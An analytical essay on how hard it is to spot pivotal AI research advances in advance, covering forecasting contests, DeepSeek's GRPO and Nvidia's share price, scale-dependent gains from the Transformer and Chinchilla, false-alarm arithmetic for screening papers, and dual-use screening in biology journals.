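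No published analysis separates the effects of these papers. The first two came out within a week of each other, along with OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and the forecast gives only a single date. Even if forecasters were right to revise it, a monitor could not have told from the date which method to worry about.

Forecasters had good reason to expect faster progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, had the company Hypermind run a forecasting contest with cash prizes. One question asked for the best score that any AI would have reached by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The record was 6.9%, and the combined forecast was 12.7%. The actual result was 50.3%, from a Google system that combined PaLM with chain-of-thought reasoning and a vote among many attempted answers. The forecasters did not overlook these methods, which were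 not public when the contest began, but they gave far too little weight to the possibility that something similar would be developed.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On 27 January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. DeepSeek caused the drop, though it had been publishing the relevant papers for almost a year.

The first was *DeepSeekMath*, posted on 5 February 2024, which introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score compared with the rest of its group:

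A_i = (r_i − average) / standard deviation

where r_i is the reward for answer i. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely. Earlier methods often needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer should be, and GRPO saves memory by doing without it.

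Little in the paper suggested what would follow. GRPO raised a small model's score on the MATH test from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek's researchers suggested that the training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its underlying abilities.

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and posted the technical report a day later. V3 rivalled the best American chat models, and DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Specialists noticed immediately. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked on the tiny budget on the day of the release. But Nvidia's shares rose to a record close eleven days after the release.

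On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that generates a long chain of reasoning before its answer and matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained its V3 base model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The model's score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's closing price |
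|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | DeepSeek posts the V3 report | $137 |
| 6 January 2025 | Record close | $149 |
| 17 January | Last trading day before R1 | $138 |
| 23 January | R1 has been public for three days | $147 |
| 24 January | Press coverage grows | $143 |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app tops Apple's US download chart | $118 |
| 28 January | Partial rebound | $129 |
| 20 February | Most of the loss recovered | $140 |
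| 25 June | New record close | $154 |

Share prices therefore did not reflect DeepSeek's advances until 51 weeks after the GRPO paper, a month after the V3 report and a week after R1. Nvidia's shares rose by about 7% in the first three trading days after R1's release, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Little technical information came out between that Thursday and the crash on Monday, but more people had heard of DeepSeek by then.

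Some investors may have read the V3 report in December and correctly decided that it was no threat to Nvidia. Total demand for computing power is the number of tasks people give to AI multiplied by the computing power each task needs. When a new method cuts the computing power per task to a tenth, total demand falls if usage grows fivefold and rises if it grows twentyfold. A pivotal advance can therefore leave Nvidia's share price unchanged. In early February, Alphabet and Amazon announced spending plans of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year, which suggested that demand would keep growing.

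The recovery is consistent with investors having overreacted, but doesn't prove that they did, since much other news affected the shares before June. It also doesn't show that the advance was unimportant. R1 made public a powerful way of training models, which other developers soon copied. GRPO itself may not have been essential, because OpenAI had already built o1 without publishing its method, and other forms of reinforcement learning can do a similar job.

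Anyone watching Nvidia's share price for signs of an advance would also have had false alarms, because it sometimes fell for reasons unrelated to any new method. It fell by 9.5% on 3 September 2024 amid worries about the economy and AI spending, and dropped sharply again in April 2025 over American tariffs.

Bond markets may also respond to AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American interest rates tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. But developers release a model after putting its new methods to use, and Andrews and Farboodi did not test whether investors react to papers.

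Investors who can question engineers and try out a technology have a better chance of spotting advances early. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in AI. He had dismissed some earlier work by Google and OpenAI, but changed his mind after Microsoft tried to reproduce Google's BERT, which took about six months because Microsoft's computing systems weren't good enough. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, almost a year before the GPT-3 paper. The email became public only through an antitrust case against Google, and there is no way to count similar internal warnings that came to nothing.

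## Why is importance hard to see in the paper itself?

Reviewers, authors, AI systems and forecasters all have a poor or unproven record of picking out the papers that matter most. They may be bad judges, but a new paper also often lacks the evidence they would need. Its experiments may be too small to show how useful the method will become, or others may be unable to reproduce the improvement. The method may need hardware, data or techniques that don't exist yet. Luck may also affect which of several good ideas people take up.

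### Gains that grow with scale

Most improvements to language models are small. In component tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the SwiGLU activation function gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17 over an older activation function, rotary position encodings gave 1.44 over the original encodings, and the AdamW training algorithm gave 1.67 over a simpler method. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each block of the network instead of after it.

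These gains also overlap. When the researchers reversed four of the later changes at once, the Transformer lost a factor of 1.33, much less than the 3.55 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer differed from the other changes because its gain grew with the computing power used. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each. Loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

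LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Early Transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 / C^0.089

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The exponents look similar, but the difference between them has a large effect. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C operations:

gain ≈ C^0.328 / 13,000

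Every tenfold increase in C therefore roughly doubles the gain.

A researcher who compared the two designs at equal budgets could easily miss that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. On these curves, its loss is lower than the LSTM's by 0.54 at 10^16 operations and by 0.51 at 10^22, so its lead appears to shrink slightly. But the LSTM's loss falls so slowly at large scale that it would need nearly 1,300 times as much computation to catch up at 10^22 operations, compared with 14 times as much at 10^16.

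Two hypothetical papers each include an experiment at 10^16 operations. One describes a tweak with a gain of 1.5 at every scale. The other describes a new architecture with a gain of only 1.2 at that scale, but this gain grows as fast as the Transformer's did. A sensible reader would prefer the tweak. At 10^22 operations, roughly the budget of a notable model in 2023, the tweak's gain would still be 1.5, while the architecture's would be about 112.

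### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The Chinchilla result is an example of an advance that small experiments would have missed. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published advice under which a developer with ten times as much computing power would make a model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, after training more than 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model and text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in computing power. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat one with 280 billion that had used a similar amount of computation.

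Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated how much computation Kaplan's advice would waste. The table shows their result beside the Transformer's gain and the two imaginary papers.

| Operations used in training | Early Transformer over LSTM | Chinchilla over Kaplan | Imaginary architecture | Imaginary tweak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
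| 10^18 | 62 | 1.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 133 | 1.0 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 10^20 | 283 | 1.2 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 10^22 | 1,290 | 3.4 | 112 | 1.5 |
| 10^24 | 5,830 | 18 | 508 | 1.5 |

Chinchilla's advantage over Kaplan's recipe shrinks between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, and at 10^19 the two recipes are equally good. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected Kaplan's to do better at larger scales. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the study's small models and partly to technical choices, such as not counting some parameters.

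The Transformer's gain in the table assumes that developers balance model size and data well. Dividing that gain by the Chinchilla gain gives roughly the study's factor of 352 for the Transformer alone. The gains from the two advances multiply to about 1,300, out of a total gain of 3,360, which is the 88% share on a logarithmic scale.

Scale is a better explanation for why people could have missed Chinchilla than for why they only partly recognized the Transformer's importance. By the same extrapolation, the Transformer's gain was already about 77 at typical 2017 budgets, and "Attention Is All You Need" reported a large saving in computation. Readers had good evidence that the method was efficient, but almost none that its advantage would keep growing.

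### How far to trust the curves

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, while current language models have billions or more. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into huge errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues fixed the curves to the measured loss at 10^16 operations and changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Without fixing the curves, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The Transformer and Chinchilla accounted for most of the progress in every version, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the multipliers.

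The research group Epoch AI described an earlier version of the extrapolation as heroic and pointed out that scale dependence might change with scale. It also suspects that much of the progress credited to algorithms came from better training data, which the study did not test. The LSTM may also look worse than it is, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might improve the LSTM's curve.

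However, the study may have overlooked some scale dependence. It estimates that mixture of experts gives a constant gain of at most a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with scale, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20.

Small experiments can also make a method look too good. Forethought cites research in which filtering out low-quality training data helped at small budgets but hurt at large ones. So a reader can't assume that every promising method will do even better in a bigger model.

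Forethought also argues that larger compute budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly written version would beat an LSTM by so much that its inventors could hardly overlook the difference. But larger budgets also make new methods worthwhile, and those may look as unimpressive in small experiments as the imaginary architecture does at 10^16 operations.

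### Most improvements fail the next test

Even a large reported gain may not be real. By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer, yet most widely used models were close to the original. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of these changes using the same code, the same training settings and a standard model of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance.

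Coding errors are an unlikely explanation. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct. Unsuitable settings are harder to rule out, because the team deliberately did not adjust them for each method. It did try 25 other configurations for one design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first result, and neither matched the ordinary Transformer.

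Most of the changes that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase used for the test. A method may work best where its inventors developed it, which would make even this comparison somewhat unfair. Still, the helpful changes included SwiGLU, the rescaling step RMSNorm and mixture of experts, all now common in large language models. A shared test of moderate size therefore identified several methods that lasted, although it may also have helped make them popular.

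In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Six seemed to help, but 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold carry a 62% chance of at least one false success. After the researchers corrected for this, only two improvements remained. Training with one of them crashed in all three attempts on a three-billion-parameter model. The other had raised average accuracy on 12 tests by just 0.9 percentage points.

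Small tests seem better at showing whether a change helps than how much it will help. All seven promising changes that finished training in the larger, three-billion-parameter model still helped, but their ranking changed. One combination rose from seventh place to first, and the best method in the smaller model fell to sixth. The new ranking is uncertain because each method had only one run.

Such tests can miss good methods too. Zhao and colleagues tried hyper-connections and attention residuals, whose inventors had reported benefits in much larger models, and found that both made their models worse. The benefits may appear only at the larger scale. The team also used an incomplete version of hyper-connections, because its code could not support the full design.

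### Weak baselines

Optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, have a similar record. AdamW has been the usual choice for years, although many papers have reported alternatives that train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In September 2025, two teams compared the alternatives under the same conditions.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025; not the Wen who tested predictions of research results) adjusted the settings of AdamW and ten rival optimizers separately. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. Many earlier papers had compared their new optimizer with a badly adjusted AdamW. In one popular recipe for a small model, changing a single setting made AdamW itself twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those reported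 for new optimizers.

The second team, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and recommended different optimizers. AdEMAMix and MARS did best in their largest standard models, which had 720 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues preferred optimizers such as Muon and Soap. The best choice also changed with the length of training and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment.

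Wen and colleagues suspect that small batches favoured MARS in the experiments by Semenov and colleagues. But Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved with larger ones, so small batches can't be the whole explanation. If two careful teams that trained thousands of models can't agree on the best optimizer, someone who reads only the original papers has little chance of identifying it.

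These failures make scepticism about new methods reasonable. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about five of the more than 40 methods in the 2021 test were meaningful improvements. Nearly every paper that proposes a method reports that it works, so such a report is only weak evidence. A reader who gives each new method about a one-in-eight chance of being a meaningful improvement will usually be right to doubt it, but will doubt a pivotal method just as much.

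### Methods that wait for something else

A method can be sound and well tested but of little use until other people supply what it lacks. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used convolutional networks, a design for recognizing images, to read handwritten digits. The design became dominant only after 2012, when a convolutional network, AlexNet, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its inventors trained it with two graphics chips on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that dated from 2009. Companies had developed such chips largely for video games. To foresee the design's success, a reader in 1989 would have had to predict that such chips and photograph collections would exist.

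In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the chips and software available at the time, and that an idea that needs different hardware may look like a failure. By contrast, the Transformer's calculations suited chips that already existed.

DeepSeek's training method GRPO depends on the strength of the model it trains, because it compares the model's answers to the same problem with one another. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. The chance that a group of n answers contains at least one correct one is

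1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the model's chance of getting a single answer right. With 16 answers, a weak model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gets a useful group only 1.6% of the time. A stronger model that succeeds once in ten attempts gets one 81% of the time. The formula for GRPO is the same in both cases, but the weak model would waste nearly all of its training.

This may be why the modest results in the first GRPO paper were a poor guide to the reasoning model DeepSeek released a year later. We can't be sure, because DeepSeek also changed the data, the rewards and the amount of training. Forethought thinks this sort of reinforcement learning probably improves with scale, but says nobody has measured the effect cleanly.

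Readers can sometimes see that a paper's importance depends on later work. Readers of the early diffusion papers could see that the pictures needed to improve, but not whether anyone would improve them or whether a rival method would improve faster.

### Luck and imitation

People also copy one another's choices, so a different idea might have become the most popular if history had started again. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this with music in an experiment they published in *Science* in 2006. They invited 14,341 people to a website where visitors could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands.

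The researchers randomly assigned some visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any difference in outcome between them had to come from chance and from people's influence on one another.

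To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, the researchers compared its share of all downloads in each pair of worlds and took the average difference:

u = average of |m_j − m_k|

where m_j and m_k are the song's shares in worlds j and k. Success was more unpredictable when people could see download counts, and popular songs took a larger share of the total. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity.

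Quality, measured by downloads in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could end up almost anywhere. The song ranked 26th in quality came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

Citations probably work in a similar way, since researchers can see which papers are popular and lose nothing by citing them. Astrophysics papers that happened to appear first in a day's list got more citations, which supports this. Choosing a training method is different because, although there is no correct answer about which song to like, a developer can measure which method needs less computing power. Ignoring a 77-fold gain would cost a lot of money. Imitation is more likely to affect a developer's choice between two optimizers that differ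 by 5%, and neither of those is likely to be pivotal.

Luck could still matter for a pivotal method at an early stage. Researchers improve an idea that attracts attention and neglect its rivals, so it later looks as if it had been the better idea from the start. The LSTM's unexplored settings are a mild example, and the Transformer got good first results partly because Noam Shazeer joined the project by chance. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody can rerun the history of AI.

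### A result that anyone could run

Some results can be judged without such guesswork. HAWK was an experimental system for digital signatures, which let computers verify where a message came from. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team including Leo Ducas designed it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

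On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. An Anthropic researcher had developed it with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview in about 60 hours. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

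The designers had more than a day to check the attack, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June. But it was easy to check, since anyone can create a random HAWK-256 key, run the published code and see whether it recovers the secret. This is expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). Cryptographers also agree in advance on what counts as success, so nobody had to wait for citations or a larger experiment.

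Anthropic published a second result the same day, and it was much harder to check. The model found an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But the attack requires 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model developed the attack in about a week, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

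HAWK's weakness was obvious only once the attack existed. Anthropic reports that the first AI agent to investigate the key idea rejected it too early as infeasible, and a second agent found a way to make it work. The test proved that HAWK-256 was weak, but it left open how far AI systems would change cryptography, which is the sort of question a monitor of pivotal advances has to answer.

### What better tests could settle

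Independent tests could clear up much of the confusion over improvements that fail to carry over. These tests mainly need a properly tuned baseline, several runs to measure random variation, and more than one codebase. None of this requires a frontier lab's budget. The comparison by Semenov and colleagues took about 30,000 GPU-hours, and most of the models were small.

Testing at several scales could reveal some growing gains with little compute. In the earlier example, the imaginary architecture's gain rises from 1.2 at 10^16 operations to 5.4 at 10^18. A GPU that performs 10^14 useful operations a second can finish a run of 10^18 in under three hours. Recognizing Chinchilla's gain would have taken much more compute, because it was still only 1.2 at 10^20 operations. A single run at 10^22 operations, where the gain is 3.4, would keep 1,000 such GPUs busy for more than a day. Tests can't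 reveal a gain that first appears at a scale too large for anyone to run.

Tests can also reduce the influence of fame, if the testers choose methods at random or don't know who invented them. But tests can't include a chip, dataset or stronger model that doesn't exist yet, so a method that fails for lack of one would need another test once the missing part is available. They also can't show which neglected ideas would have succeeded with more attention.

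## How many false alarms would a monitor of published papers raise?

Testing one new method at several scales takes few resources, but nobody has the resources to test every published method. A monitor therefore has to choose which papers to examine closely, and any detector, whether a panel of experts or an AI system, will sometimes flag ordinary papers. Because pivotal papers are so rare, even a very good detector would flag far more ordinary papers than pivotal ones.

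### One conference, three pivotal papers

NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, by the count of Su and colleagues. Suppose three of them are pivotal. This is a generous guess, since just two advances, the Transformer and the Chinchilla result, account for most of the progress up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of pivotal papers (its sensitivity) and 1% of ordinary ones (its false-positive rate). Then

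hits = 3 × 0.90 = 2.7

false alarms = 21,572 × 0.01 ≈ 216

precision = 2.7 / (2.7 + 216) ≈ 1.2%

A flag from the detector raises the chance that a paper is pivotal from about one in 7,200 to about one in 81, which still means 80 false alarms for every hit. If the detector's misses are independent, there is also a 27% chance that it misses at least one of the three pivotal papers.

For half of all alarms to be right, there can be only 2.7 false alarms, so the detector can wrongly flag only about one ordinary paper in 8,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is this good, we would have to run it on about 24,000 ordinary papers without a single false alarm. We would also have to wait years to be sure that those papers were ordinary.

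The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 | 216 | 1.2% |
| One pivotal paper | 0.9 | 216 | 0.4% |
| Ten pivotal papers | 9 | 216 | 4% |
| Sensitivity of 50% | 1.5 | 216 | 0.7% |
| False-positive rate of 10% | 2.7 | 2,157 | 0.1% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 2.7 | 22 | 11% |
| 60,000 submissions, still three pivotal | 2.7 | 600 | 0.4% |

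Raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase precision only to 1.4%. A lower false-positive rate helps much more.

The hypothetical detector is also far better than any that researchers have tested. If its scores follow bell curves, it would rank a pivotal paper above an ordinary one 99.5% of the time. The best systems for predicting which of two methods works better are right about 77% of the time. At that accuracy, a detector that flagged 1% of ordinary papers would catch about one pivotal paper in ten. It would raise the same 216 false alarms and catch an expected 0.3 pivotal papers. This catch rate assumes that pivotal papers stand out no more than the winners in those tests did.

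### Adding a second check

One remedy is to act only on papers that two detectors both flag. If the second is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it flags 1% of the first one's 216 false alarms, which leaves about two. It also flags 90% of the 2.7 hits, which leaves 2.4. This raises precision from 1.2% to 53%.

Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes. If each has a false-positive rate of f, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both wrongly flag an ordinary paper is

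f² + ρf(1 − f)

When f is 1%, the first term is 0.01%, so even a small correlation makes the second term much larger than the first. The table assumes that the detectors' results on pivotal papers have the same correlation.

| Correlation | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 24 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 66 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 109 | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 216 | 1.2% |

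Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a likely example of correlated errors. A monitor that required online excitement, an ICLR oral and a high early citation count would still have flagged them, because enthusiasm for the same idea probably contributed to all three. The matched comparison with perceptrons would have been a better second check because it relied on new experiments.

A low correlation isn't enough, though, because it can come from noise. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' choices of orals and spotlights had a correlation of only about 0.08, largely because the choices were so noisy. Two committees that noisy would seldom both pick a pivotal paper either.

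A second check can be weaker than the first and still help if it uses different evidence. Suppose an independent laboratory tests every flagged method, and 80% of the pivotal ones pass but only 5% of the others. That would leave 2.2 hits and 11 false alarms, a precision of 17%. More than 5% of the others might pass, because ordinary papers that the first detector wrongly flags are probably better than average.

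If missing a pivotal paper is worse than wasting time on a false alarm, a monitor could act when either detector flags a paper. Two independent detectors would together catch 99% of pivotal papers but raise about 429 false alarms.

### What an error costs

Whether 216 false alarms are too many depends on what happens next. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the precision, B is the benefit of acting on a pivotal paper and C is the cost of acting on an ordinary one. At a precision of 1.2%, the benefit must be about 80 times the cost.

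A second look easily meets this condition. If an expert spends two days on each flagged paper at $1,000 a day, the total is about $440,000, or $160,000 for each pivotal paper found. A government or a large AI company could afford that. The greater risk may be that people stop paying attention. If the alarms were spread evenly over a year, the experts would get about four a week, but only one every four or five months would be for a pivotal paper.

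Restricting publication at the same precision would hold back 80 ordinary papers for each pivotal one, and other researchers could not check those papers or build on them. If the harm from restricting an ordinary paper is a third of the benefit from restricting a pivotal one, precision would have to exceed 25% for the restrictions to do more good than harm.

The best argument for accepting more false alarms is that a release, unlike a restriction, cannot be reversed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that, partly for this reason, more than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on certain infectious-disease data, similar to those on sensitive health records. Controlling this narrow class of data should cause fewer mistakes than restricting every paper a detector flags. For most AI research, a restriction would come too late anyway, because a monitor first sees a paper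 when the preprint is already public.

Flagging also has risks. *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal for a screening project, warns that a list of flagged papers could direct less sophisticated bad actors to ideas that experts consider dangerous. Rejected papers might also end up together in one less careful outlet, where they would be easier to find. The proposal's author thinks these risks are manageable.

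### What authors foresaw

A pivotal paper need not be dangerous, so danger has to be judged separately. If only one of the three pivotal papers is dangerous, about one alarm in 240 points to a dangerous advance. A detector of pivotal papers would also miss dangerous papers that aren't pivotal, such as one describing a new way around a chatbot's safety rules.

In 2020 NeurIPS asked its authors to make that judgment by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 statements in the published papers and found that the statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers in effect declined to give one, which the rules allowed if the question did not apply. This share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications. Authors used words related to "positive" an average of 4.6 times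 per statement, compared with 3.6 for words related to "negative".

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, and effects on jobs and on the media in about 6% each. Efficiency came up in 30%, mostly as an advantage. A monitor would also have to consider its risks, because a method that makes training cheaper makes it cheaper for people who want to do harm too.

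Many of the warnings were too general to help a reader decide which papers to worry about. One group noted that any reinforcement learning method could have military uses and that its own was "no exception". Another group argued that its method only improved on existing capabilities and was therefore unlikely to make misuse easier. That is a reasonable point about one paper, but a long series of such improvements can make a large difference.

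The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the GPT-3 paper and discussed misuse such as misinformation, spam and phishing. Ho and colleagues warned in their diffusion paper that models like theirs make it easier to produce fake images of public figures. Two of that year's most important papers thus described problems that turned out to be real. But such warnings about text and image generators were common in 2020, so they are weak evidence that the researchers knew their own papers were special. Neither Ashurst and colleagues nor Nanayakkara and colleagues compared the statements with later events, so there is no measure of how often the predictions were right.

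Authors also had a reason to play down harm, because NeurIPS said it might reject papers on ethical grounds, though not solely because of their impact statements. In 2021 it stopped requiring the statement and instead used a checklist to ask authors whether they had discussed potential negative effects.

### Learning from human preferences

A paper's consequences can be hard to judge, even for an author who thinks about safety all the time. On 12 June 2017, the day the Transformer preprint appeared, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind posted *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to give AI systems goals too complex to write as a formula.

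In their method, a person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each moment of a clip a reward. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards for clips A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance. The AI system then practises behaviour that earns a high predicted reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

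The paper's experiments involved simulated robots and Atari games, not language. Christiano and Alec Radford tried the idea on an LSTM language model in mid-2017, but the results didn't look promising enough to continue on a larger scale. Five years later, a version of the method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

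Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 post. He argued that researchers need to get a basic method working before they can study how it fails, and that other people would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added something like $10 billion to investment in AI. He also doubted that others would soon have built RLHF systems themselves. He said that in the year and a half after GPT-3, Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own, and it had hired many of the same people.

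Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought training on good example dialogues, without RLHF, would have had much the same effect. He estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved so erratically that critics saw it as evidence for Habryka's view. They believed Microsoft had used the next-best training method, but they were relying on a guess by Gwern. Developers later used direct preference optimization, which suggests that human preferences were valuable but also shows that developers can train on them without reinforcement learning.

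If well-informed people could not agree on how important RLHF was even after ChatGPT was famous, a monitor had little chance of judging it in 2017. The paper would also have been hard to label simply safe or dangerous, because RLHF made chatbots more useful and attracted money to AI, but developers also use it to train models to refuse harmful requests.

### Dual-use screening in biology

Biologists have more experience with this problem. They call research "dual-use" if people could use it for good or harm. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, some authors asked the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) to let them leave critical information out of their papers. In *Preserving Scientific Integrity and Safeguarding Our Citizens*, a speech he gave as the society's president, Atlas (2003) said that recognizing what is dangerous to publish was "the real problem".

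*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how ASM's 16 journals now screen manuscripts in stages. Software searches for worrying phrases and for pathogens and toxins on a government list, and people answer questions about possible misuse. The editor-in-chief reviews any flagged manuscript and may consult a committee of biosecurity experts. As of February 2023, ASM had never rejected a manuscript or removed details from one over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an editorial.

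Other journals rarely withhold papers either. *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (Nightingale, 2015) cites a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a manuscript on biosecurity grounds alone. It also describes a journal that had rejected two, one about hiding smallpox virus from the usual tests and one that modelled airborne anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper later appeared elsewhere.

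Journals have published even the most disputed papers. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, editors and advisers eventually supported publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, two types of bird flu and synthetic horsepox. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* attributes this partly to American policy, which since 1985 has offered only open publication or classification.

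These counts don't show how well the screening works, because few manuscripts may have been dangerous, editors may have missed some, or they may have decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many journals have little experience with dual-use papers. In a survey in *One Study, Two Paths*, only 12 of 155 life-science journals had a written dual-use policy, and nine had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that institutions published little about how they made these assessments.

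We know more about the numbers for preprints. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened 52,713 preprints posted over two years on the biology server bioRxiv. A keyword search selected 2,361 (4.5%). GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these and scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. If it flagged the other selected papers at the same rate, the total would be about 550 preprints, which is 1% of those screened, or about five a week.

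We can't tell how many of these flags are false alarms, because no experts checked them on a large scale. The system also flagged a 2026 preprint from outside this set, a study of how bat coronaviruses could spread to other species, despite its obvious public-health purpose. When the model scored the same papers three times, its scores were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on only eight of the 17 criteria. Sharma and colleagues also describe some criteria differently in different parts of their paper, so it isn't always clear what a flag means.

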